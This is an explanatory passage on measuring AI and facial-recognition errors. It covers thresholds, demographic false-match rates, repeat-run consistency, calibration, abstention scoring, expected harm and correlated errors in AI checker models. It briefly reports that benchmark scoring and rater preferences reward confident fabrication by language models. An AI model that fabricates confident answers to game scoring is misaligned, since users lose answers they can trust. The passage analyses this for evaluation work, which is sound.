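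Net benefit, which the medical statisticians Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed in 2006 for judging prediction models, puts the costs in through the alert threshold t:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

When t is 1/51, each false alarm cancels a fiftieth of a true positive, so a net benefit of 80 per 10,000 letters is worth as much as catching 80 urgent letters with no false alarms. Flagging nothing scores zero. Flagging everything scores 1,840 in the first clinic, which is higher than the original screener's score but not the rival's. Net benefit is useful for deciding whether to use a system at all. Each figure holds only for one base rate and one weighting of misses against false alarms, so analysts usually plot net benefit over a range of values of t. People who disagree about the weighting can then each find the result for their own.

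Statisticians still argue about threshold-free summaries such as AUROC. David Hand argued in 2009 that AUROC is incoherent as a measure of loss. If users always choose the best threshold for their costs, AUROC amounts to an average loss over many possible cost ratios, with weights that differ from one system to the next. Peter Flach and colleagues replied in 2011 that the problem comes from assuming ideal thresholds, and that AUROC is a coherent measure of average loss if users choose thresholds without knowing the best one.

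Both arguments concern averages over thresholds, but a clinic will use only one threshold. A buyer who knows roughly how serious each kind of error is has little use for AUROC once the provider has given sensitivity and specificity at several thresholds. AUROC is more useful to a researcher comparing methods across hospitals with different base rates, because it doesn't change with the base rate as long as each kind of letter, urgent or routine, is similar from one hospital to the next.

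### Facial recognition in a crowd

Official tests of police facial recognition in the UK report results at several thresholds. In live facial recognition, the system compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts an officer when the similarity score reaches a set threshold. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (March 2026) is the latest in a series by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute.

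The test used 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. They had walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022, about ten times each. The laboratory ran the recordings through Corsight's algorithm, first with the volunteers' pictures on the watchlist, to measure sensitivity, and then without them, so any match was a false positive.

The last column below applies the results to a hypothetical crowd of 30,000, about as large as those in the London recordings. Ten people in the crowd are on the watchlist, which contains 18,000 images.

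| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate, 180,000 images | Expected rate, 18,000 images | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 1 in 830 | 21% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 | 37% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 | 63% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 | 85% |

In this crowd, lowering the threshold from 60 to 55 would add about 14 false alerts for each extra listed person found. Lowering it from 50 to 45 would add nearly 100. A police force that chose 45 would be acting as if missing a listed person were about 100 times as bad as wrongly alerting an officer to someone else. That might be reasonable if the listed person were a kidnapper, but hardly if they were a shoplifter. These ratios are rough, because the test produced only seven false alerts at threshold 55 and two at 60.

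There were no false alerts at threshold 63, where sensitivity was 83.1%, but that doesn't show that the true false alert rate is zero. If all of the nearly 4,000 passes were independent, the upper limit of the Wilson interval would be about 0.1%. But the same volunteers walked past repeatedly, and counting each of them once raises the upper limit to about 1%.

The size of the watchlist matters because the system compares each face with every image on it. NIST distinguishes the false match rate, the chance that two pictures of different people match, from the false positive identification rate, the chance that a search for somebody who isn't in the database returns anyone. At threshold 55, the false positive identification rate was 0.17% with 180,000 images, so the false match rate must have been roughly 1 in 100 million. When such rates are small, a database ten times as large produces about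 ten times as many false positives. The laboratory used this rule to estimate the rates for shorter watchlists and didn't measure them directly.

The base rate can be much lower than in the invented crowd. By June 2026, British Transport Police had scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against such surveillance. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that by September the total had passed 500,000, apparently in the same trial, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the system. The false positive rate was tiny, but the predictive value in June was zero. Nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert, so these figures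 can't show whether the system missed any.

### Error rates by group

Police also search for a suspect after a crime by comparing a still image, often from CCTV, with stored custody photographs. The UK's Police National Database holds about 19 million of these photographs, and forces run around 25,000 searches a month. The National Physical Laboratory tested the database's Cognitec algorithm for *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), using better-quality pictures of the same 401 volunteers to search about 180,000 images.

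| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |

The overall rate of 2.7% at a threshold of 0.80 is an average of very different rates. It was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so a table by ethnicity alone would also have hidden a large difference. The rate for Black subjects was over 100 times the rate for white subjects, but the white figure appears to come from a single person's false matches, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

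Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives but created a new gap in sensitivity, which was then 98% for Asian subjects, 91% for white subjects and 87% for Black subjects. In these searches, a false match harms somebody in the database, who may become a suspect, whereas a miss mainly hinders the investigation.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of this test reports that, at the setting police use, the search returns the true match over 99% of the time if it is in the database. It gives no false positive rate, saying only that the algorithm is more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances". In the laboratory's table, every threshold with a sensitivity of 99% or more had a false positive rate of at least 2.7%. The real database is about 100 times as large as the test one. The simple scaling rule fails here because 100 times 2.7% exceeds 100%, but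 a threshold that gave a 2.7% rate in the test is likely to give a far higher one on the real database.

A police force may also prefer high sensitivity. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces objected to a higher match threshold because it returned fewer potential suspects, even though it reduced the bias.

The mix of people the police search for also affects who is falsely matched. With equal numbers of searches for each of six groups and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrest numbers, their share fell to 9% and that of white men rose from 4% to 29%. The laboratory concluded that this mix can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does. But the reweighted figures still show the bias, since Black women accounted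 for about 1% of those arrests and 9% of the false matches, and white men for 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false matches.

In the March 2026 test of live facial recognition, the laboratory called Corsight's algorithm equitable at threshold 55 because the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. Only three volunteers had any of the seven false alerts, so this is weak evidence of equality. The group rates imply that one Black woman triggered five of them, on about half of her walks. At threshold 50 the differences were significant, and the estimated false alert rate for Black women was 1 in 375 with 18,000 images on the watchlist. College of Policing guidance suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000, so the laboratory judged this setting inequitable. With 1,800 images at the same threshold, the estimated rate falls to about 1 in 3,700 and the verdict changes to equitable.

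Science & Technology in Policing's summary page, *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, reports that the laboratory considered thresholds of 50, 55 and 63, but it compares groups only at 55 and 63. An officer who read only the summary would not learn that lowering the threshold from 55 to 50 could bring back a large gap between groups.

Thresholds also don't transfer between algorithms, because each scores on its own scale. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* recounts how campaigners noticed that Essex Police had promised to set its Corsight system "at 0.6 or above" to equalise false positive rates. That figure came from the laboratory's test of a different algorithm, made by NEC.

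The Home Office plans to replace Cognitec's algorithm with one from Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), every true match scored at least 3,981 and no false match scored above 3,051, so any threshold in between gave no errors for any group. This is a clear improvement on Cognitec's results with the same pictures. But the pictures were generally sharp and well posed, unlike much CCTV, and the test database was again a small fraction of the real one. With a threshold low enough to give false positives in 5% of searches, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, though the differences by ethnicity and gender were not statistically significant. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) also reports group differences in NIST's September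 2026 results for one-to-one matching.

The harm from a false match depends on what officers do next. The Home Office says a trained operator and an investigating officer must both review each match and look for other evidence. If they do, most false matches waste a few minutes of work. But in November 2026 the police inspectorate found that some investigators didn't know a match was intelligence, not evidence (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026, summarising a Guardian report). In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on a match and taken inappropriate action. Each false match does more harm on average in a force with weak checks, so by the threshold formula that force should require a higher score before it acts.

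### Answers in free text

Many AI systems write text instead of answering yes or no, so these measures apply to them only if someone can turn the output into yes-or-no judgements. This is fairly easy for refusals. Refusing a harmless request is a false alarm, and helping with a harmful one is a miss. A filter that scans a chatbot's answers for dangerous content is an ordinary screener, so all of the measures and the base-rate effect apply to it. If 1 answer in 10,000 is dangerous, about 99% of the alerts from a filter with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity will be false alarms.

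Precision and sensitivity work best for assessing the content of a text because they don't use true negatives. Suppose a system summarises a referral letter, and a doctor has listed ten facts that the summary should include. The summary makes 12 statements, of which nine match the list and three are false. Its precision is 9/12, or 75%, its sensitivity is 9/10, or 90%, and its F1 is 0.82.

Specificity requires counting the false statements the system could have made but didn't, and there is no limit to those. Accuracy and the Matthews coefficient depend on the same count, so they have no definite value either. AUROC works only for a narrower task, such as checking whether a system's confidence scores separate its true statements from its false ones.

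Even precision depends on how the doctor divides the text into claims. If one of the false statements were counted as three claims, the same summary would have a precision of 64%. Sensitivity depends on a list of required facts, which experts have to write. Leaving out sensitivity would still be a serious gap, because most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study of medical advice were omissions, which a precision score would not have counted.

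The harm each kind of error does also depends on what the text is for. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a moderately accurate speech recognition transcript, which is good enough for a voicemail but not for a court case. The threshold formula can account for this if the system attaches a calibrated probability to each statement. If a false statement in a summary does nine times as much harm as leaving out a true one, the system should include a statement only when it is more than 90% likely to be true.

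## Consistency and stated confidence

Accuracy, sensitivity and precision are averages, and two systems with the same average can differ greatly in how consistently they succeed. Suppose two AI agents each complete 90% of an office's tasks on average. The steady agent always completes the same 90% and always fails the rest. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of completing any task on any run. If the office picks a task at random and runs it five times, the steady agent has a 90% chance of succeeding every time, while the erratic agent's chance is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

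On five different tasks picked at random, each agent has a 59% chance of completing all five. Consistency therefore matters most for repeated work, such as a monthly report or a question that hundreds of customers ask.

Consistency also affects what the office can do about failures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that a fixed set of failures allows targeted fixes. Staff can learn which tasks the steady agent fails and do those themselves. They can't do this with the erratic agent, but they can correct more of its errors by running it several times and taking the majority answer. If the tasks are yes-or-no questions and the runs are independent, the majority answer from three runs is right 97% of the time for the erratic agent and still 90% for the steady one.

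### At least once or every time

Testers use two measures of repeated performance, with confusingly similar names:

pass@k = chance that at least one of k runs succeeds

pass^k = chance that all k runs succeed

For the steady agent, pass@k and pass^k are both 90% for any k. For the erratic agent, pass@k is 99.999% and pass^k is 59% when k = 5.

Pass@k suits work where success is easy to recognise, as when a programmer has a good set of automatic tests. It also suits a safety tester who wants to know whether an attacker with many tries could get a dangerous answer. Pass^k suits an agent whose every action takes effect, such as one that issues refunds. Pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, is the relevant figure for a user who asks once and acts on the answer. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats pass@1 as a central measure because users shouldn't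 have to repeat their requests.

To estimate pass^k for a task, a tester runs it n times, counts c successes, and works out what share of all possible sets of k runs contains only successes:

pass^k = (ways to choose k of the c successes) / (ways to choose k of the n runs)

If a system succeeds in five of six runs, five of the 15 possible sets of four runs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 48%, but that method overestimates pass^4 on average.

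*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses the shortcut in a test of 507 business tasks, with 20 runs each. It puts pass^20 for GPT-5.2 at 11.75%, although the model completed only 44 tasks (8.7%) in all 20 runs. The models still differ widely. Kimi-K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but its pass^20 was only 18%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single-run accuracy (58%) but second on pass^20 (47%), so an office that needed consistent results could overlook it in a ranking by accuracy.

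### Easy tasks, sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* applies the stricter standard to simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four, and each of 18 models answered every prompt six times. The main measure estimates the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of a family's four prompts four times.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on this measure. The table shows four of the 18 models.

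| Model | One try | Same prompt, four of four right | Whole family, 16 of 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the steady agent. It almost never solved about 11 of the prompts and nearly always solved the rest. If its errors had fallen evenly and independently across prompts and runs, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. Most of its drop from 97.8% to 92.4% comes from the scoring rule, which fails a whole family if the model gets any of its four prompts wrong. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and half from variation between runs.

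Repeating the question would therefore not fix many of the errors. Longer reasoning helps much more with some kinds of task than with others. When the testers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on whole families rose from 55% to 98% for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% for vision. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers.

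These figures probably overstate how often the models fail at simple everyday requests, because the designers kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development. Individual volunteers answered 91% of the original prompts correctly, fewer than the best models did. Each volunteer had one attempt and didn't see the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

### Ten predictions

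An agent that sometimes fails is easier to use if it gives a low confidence score when it is likely to be wrong. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half.

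The Brier score combines the two. It scores each outcome as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, then averages the squared differences:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A lower score is better. Suppose two systems sort the same ten referral letters and get the same seven right. One varies its confidence from letter to letter, while the other always states 70% confidence.

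| Letter | Answer | Varied confidence | Squared error | Flat confidence | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 95% | 0.0025 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 2 | Right | 95% | 0.0025 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 3 | Right | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 4 | Right | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 5 | Right | 80% | 0.04 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 6 | Wrong | 80% | 0.64 | 70% | 0.49 |
| 7 | Right | 70% | 0.09 | 70% | 0.09 |
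| 8 | Right | 60% | 0.16 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 9 | Wrong | 50% | 0.25 | 70% | 0.49 |
| 10 | Wrong | 40% | 0.16 | 70% | 0.49 |
| Average | 70% right | 75% | 0.137 | 70% | 0.210 |

Pairing each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. When confidence varies, the right answer has the higher score in 18 pairs and ties in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 18.5/21, or 0.88. When confidence is the same for every answer, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

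Testers commonly measure calibration error by sorting predictions into bins by confidence. They calculate the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. The result depends heavily on the choice of bins. For the system with varied confidence, the error is 25 points with bins ten points wide, but only 5 points with two bins divided at 75% or with a single bin. Small samples also inflate the measured error. Even for a perfectly calibrated system, a bin with ten predictions at 70% would show an average gap of about 11 points by chance.

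The system with flat confidence has a binned error of zero under every choice of bins, although its scores give the nurse no help in deciding which letters to check. The Brier score correctly favours the varied scores. It also rewards honest reporting. If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the system states confidence c, the expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

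which is lowest when c equals p. The last term depends only on how uncertain the answer is, so Brier scores usually improve when a system becomes more accurate. A system with flat, perfectly calibrated confidence would score 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%.

### Accuracy and reliability in 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between March 2024 and May 2026 by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on twelve measures of consistency, robustness, the quality of stated confidence, and safety. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests a general assistant's web browsing and file handling, and the 26 tau-bench airline tasks that remained after faulty ones were removed. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats or made tools fail at random. After each task, the agent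 rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

Their measure of outcome consistency is

(2 × success rate − 1)², averaged over tasks

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. An earlier version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. Five runs are too few to measure consistency well for a single task, and they overstate the consistency of erratic agents. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score zero, but would average 0.2.

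Accuracy rose steadily across the two years of releases, while overall reliability rose only a little. The reliability gain was moderate on tau-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents mostly handled tool failures well, but some did much worse when an instruction was reworded.

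The overall score exaggerates the lag somewhat and is less informative than the three measures it averages: consistency, robustness and one minus the Brier score. Robustness was already between 0.84 and 0.99 for all 15 agents, so it had little room to rise. An agent that always fails also gets a perfect consistency score. On GAIA, the most accurate agent (79.2%) and the least accurate (12.9%) both scored 0.84 for outcome consistency.

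Calibration improved noticeably in newer models on both benchmarks, but discrimination improved only on tau-bench. The table shows some of the results. Its GAIA figures come from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page, which doesn't name the models. The calibration score is one minus the binned error.

| Agent | Accuracy | Calibration score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, least accurate | 12.9% | 0.38 | 0.73 |
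| GAIA, most reliable overall | 68.5% | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| GAIA, most accurate | 79.2% | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| tau-bench, Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 20.5% | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| tau-bench, GPT-5.5 (2026) | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that training has become better at reducing overconfidence. Some of the improvement in calibration could also come from higher accuracy alone. An agent that always gave 85% confidence would have a calibration score of 0.28 at 12.9% accuracy and 0.94 at 79.2%, but its stated confidence would be no more useful for telling which answers were wrong.

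The three most accurate agents on GAIA had an average AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.74 for the other 12. One possible reason is that a capable agent retries when it detects a problem, so the failures that remain are the ones it can't detect. But the agent with 68.5% accuracy had the best calibration and one of the two highest AUROCs, so an agent can be that accurate and still discriminate well between its successes and failures.

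The study has several limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. It covers two benchmarks, with one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. They measured confidence only by asking the agent, since most users have no access to a model's internal probabilities. They used an AI judge to assess safety violations, and left safety out of the overall score so that an average would not hide rare severe failures. The models tested are older than the leading models of late 2026.

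### Whether capability is enough

An agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully give 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability follows from accuracy only when accuracy is perfect, which agents are far from achieving on realistic tasks. This is their reply to critics who might say that developers should simply raise accuracy and let reliability follow.

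Capability limits how inconsistent an agent can be, even before it is perfect. The chance of at least one failure in k runs can't exceed k times the failure rate. At 99% accuracy, pass^5, the chance that all five runs succeed, must be at least 95%. At 90% accuracy it could be as low as 50%, though it wouldn't fall below 59% if runs of the same task were independent.

Capability can also improve consistency directly. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran two models three times each on diagnosing faults in computer systems. The main advantage of the stronger model, Sol, over the weaker one, Luna, was that it succeeded more dependably. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved on some runs and not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%.

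So the objection is partly right, and more so for easy tasks than for hard ones. The agents in the Princeton study succeeded at most about 80% of the time, so their results could still vary considerably between runs. A deployer can't assume that a more accurate model will be more consistent, but can easily check by running a sample of its own tasks several times. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), only 12 of the 24 tasks that passed at least once in repeated runs passed every time, and a single run could not have identified those 12.

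### When not to answer

A system with good discrimination can leave its least certain cases to a person, but ordinary benchmark scoring discourages this. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises the expected score. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that such scoring encourages confident fabrication, and that training can add to this because human raters often prefer confident answers.

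A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and an abstention earns 0, then an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − λ(1 − p). Answering is worthwhile when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 1 point, the break-even confidence is 50%. A penalty of 3 raises it to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. This is the same calculation as for an alert threshold, with a wrong answer in place of a false alarm. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that testers state the confidence target in the instructions, and that they do so in established benchmarks instead of only in special tests of fabrication. (It pairs a target of 75% with a penalty of 2, but that penalty corresponds to 67%.)

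The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose one system answers all 100 questions and gets 70 right. A more cautious system answers 75, getting 65 right, and abstains on the other 25.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answers everything | Abstains on 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 65 |
| 1 | 40 | 55 |
| 3 | −20 | 35 |

A buyer may not know the right penalty in advance, so a provider can instead report the error rate at each level of coverage, meaning the share of questions the system answers. The ten referral letters with varied confidence give the following results.

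| Lowest confidence accepted | Letters the system sorts | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 0% |
| 80% | 60% | 17% |
| 60% | 80% | 13% |
| 40% | 100% | 30% |

With good discrimination, the error rate generally falls as coverage falls, though ten letters are too few for a smooth curve. The system with flat confidence can only sort every letter, with 30% errors, or sort none. A hospital can hand the least certain half of its letters to a nurse even if the confidence scores aren't calibrated, but it needs calibrated scores to apply a break-even rule such as 90%.

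Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count it as a success when a system finds that its reasoning lacks support and refers the case to a person. This is sensible only if the tester also reports coverage, the share of cases the system decides itself, because a system that referred every case would never be wrong. Referred cases also take staff time, and staff make errors too.

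Hedging in ordinary prose is a poor substitute for a confidence score. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of language models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged answers. These figures and the reported hedging rates imply that discarding every hedged answer would remove about 17% of the answers and reduce the error rate only from about 44% to 40%. Hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56. The confidence scores that agents gave when asked in GAIA had AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.80, though on different tasks.

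## From an error rate to the risk of a particular deployment

Confidence scores can help a deployer choose which answers to check. To decide whether to use the system at all, the deployer also needs to estimate how much harm the remaining errors will do over a month or a year. The simplest estimate multiplies four quantities:

expected harm = exposure × error rate × share of errors not caught × harm per uncaught error

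Exposure is the number of times people use the system in that period. Suppose a law firm and an online retailer use the same AI system, and it is wrong 1% of the time for both. The law firm uses it to summarise 1,000 contracts a year, and a lawyer checks every summary against the contract, catching 90% of the errors. The retailer's chatbot answers 1,000,000 customer questions a year, and nobody checks its answers.

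| | Law firm | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (uses a year) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 1% |
| Share of errors not caught | 10% | 100% |
| Harm per uncaught error | €100 | €10 |
| Expected harm a year | €100 | €100,000 |

The retailer's expected harm is 1,000 times the law firm's, although the system is equally accurate for both. To reduce the retailer's expected harm to €100 through accuracy alone, the provider would have to cut the error rate to 1 in 100,000.

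Suppose the 1% comes from a test with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 2%. Expected harm is proportional to the error rate, so it ranges from €50 to €200 for the law firm and from €50,000 to €200,000 for the retailer. A larger test would add little to the comparison, because the retailer's lowest figure is 250 times the law firm's highest. But it could help the retailer if, for example, the chatbot saves €150,000 a year, because the retailer can't tell from this test whether the savings exceed the harm.

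The formula covers one kind of error at a time, so a hospital would calculate the harm from misses and from false alarms separately and add them, as in the example of the two clinics. A deployer also needs to know how much harm there would be without the AI. Saxena and colleagues, who drew on 774 AI cases, judged how risky an idea was by whether it would consistently or frequently add to the existing risk. If the law firm's trainees used to make errors in 2% of summaries, and the lawyer caught the same share of their errors as of the system's, the system cuts the expected harm from €200 to €100.

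### Which errors get through

A provider can measure the error rate, but the share of errors that staff catch depends on the deployer's own procedures. The law firm could estimate that share by planting errors. If it planted one error in each of 50 summaries and the lawyer found 45, the Wilson interval for the catch rate would run from 79% to 96%, so between 4% and 21% of errors might get through.

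Combining the lowest error rate with the lowest uncaught share gives an expected harm of about €20, and combining the highest values gives about €430. The estimates of the error rate and the uncaught share are unlikely to both be that far off in the same direction. If their errors are independent, a 95% range for the expected harm is roughly €35 to €290.

The harm per error also has to be averaged over only the errors that the lawyer misses. Suppose nine of the firm's ten errors a year would cost €50 each and the tenth would cost €550, an average of €100. If the lawyer catches the nine smaller errors and misses the tenth, the catch rate is still 90%, but the harm is €550 rather than €100.

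*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) rates the risk of using a system for a particular decision by how much the system influences that decision and by the consequences of a wrong one, including how easily someone could detect the error before it does harm. On this scale, a system that recommends whether a bank should grant a loan is high risk, and one that schedules patients' appointments is low to medium risk. These ratings are quick to produce, but they don't account separately for exposure, so a scheduling system for one clinic could get the same rating as one for a whole country.

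A deployer can sometimes reduce harm without a better model. Saxena and colleagues describe warehouses that made robots' errors rarer with well-defined floor plans and limits on pedestrian traffic. Investment banks have spent heavily on limiting the damage when trading algorithms go wrong.

Some deployers use a second AI model as the checker. How much it catches depends on whether it goes wrong on the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for yes-or-no judgements:

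share of cases where both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Suppose the system is wrong 5% of the time and the checker 10%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases, and the checker catches 90% of the system's errors. If the checker is wrong whenever the system is, both are wrong in 5% of cases, and the checker catches none of the system's errors. With a correlation of 0.25, which is about what Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' answers, both are wrong in 2.1% of cases, and the checker catches 57% of the system's errors.

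One study measured how far models' errors correlate by having 15 openly available models judge the same true-or-false claims. The correlation may be higher when one model judges another's own writing. Pairing models from different families didn't help much. In tests that read the models' judgements from their internal activity, this pairing lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the same activity, that share rose slightly. A deployer would do better to look for an accurate checker than for one from a different family.

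A deployer can detect some of the errors two models share without knowing the right answers, by asking both models about two claims of which exactly one is true, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. This check gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

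### One in a million, or 63%

A probability of harm means little until someone says which event it refers to. Suppose one use in a million causes serious harm, and 1,000 people each use the system 1,000 times a year. If the uses are independent, the same system has all of these probabilities:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A particular use causes harm | 0.0001% |
| A particular person suffers harm during the year | 0.1% |
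| Somebody suffers harm during the year | 63% |

The last figure is one minus the chance that all million uses are harmless, or 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000. The expected number of harmful uses is one a year, but some years would have several and 37% would have none.

The EU's AI Act includes the probability of harm in its definition of risk, but doesn't specify which event that probability describes. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, compare this ambiguity to a forecast of a 40% chance of rain, which could mean that it rains at some point on 40% of such days, or that it rains for 40% of the day. They point out that a provider can choose whichever reading gives the lower risk, which they call "risk hacking". A provider could also collect very little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero.

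The choice has legal consequences because the Act lets providers argue that a system in one of its listed high-risk areas poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating risk, either in the Act's impact assessment or in the Commission's later guidelines. They recommend asking for estimates under several definitions, which seems sensible and takes little work. In the example above, anyone who knows the exposure can calculate all three probabilities from one of them.

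Severity is harder to define because the Act covers harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. EU courts have occasionally valued such harm in money. One awarded a person €400 because the Commission had unlawfully transferred their data to another country. But the Commission's impact assessment concluded that effects on fundamental rights could not be expressed in money. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead, but a ranking can't be used in the expected-harm formula because it doesn't show how many mild harms are as bad as one serious harm.

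Multiplying probability by severity can make an extreme but very unlikely harm look like a minor risk. Gasiola and colleagues interpret the Act as avoiding this by considering severity first and probability only afterwards. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, however rarely it would do harm. But putting severity first can miss harm that is widely spread. If a regulator measured severity per error, it would examine the law firm (€100) before the retailer (€10), even though the retailer's errors do 1,000 times as much harm in total.

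### When many deployments fail together

Expected harm is an average, so it does not measure how bad the worst year could be. Suppose each of 100 firms has a 1% chance per year of a serious fault in its AI system. The firms could use independent systems, or they could all use one model, so that a fault in it affects all 100 firms.

| | 100 independent systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of firms with a fault | 1 | 1 |
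| Chance of a year without any fault | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that five or more firms have a fault | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 firms have a fault | practically zero | 1% |

If harm is proportional to the number of firms affected, the expected harm is the same in both cases. But harm often grows faster than the number of firms. When one hospital's system fails, other hospitals can take its patients, but they can't if all their systems fail on the same day. If harm grew with the square of the number of firms affected, the expected harm would be about 50 times as high with the shared model.

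Sharing also has advantages. One repair fixes the fault everywhere, and 100 firms together can pay for more testing than any one of them could alone. If that testing halved the chance of a fault, the expected number of faults would halve too, but in the worst case a fault would still affect all 100 firms at once.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the present situation as closer to the shared model, with a few general-purpose models underpinning applications in healthcare, finance and education. It adds that models from separate developers may also share weaknesses. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between any two firms' faults would raise the standard deviation of the number of firms affected from 1.0 to 3.3, by the same design-effect formula that applies to grouped test questions.

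### How similar models' errors are

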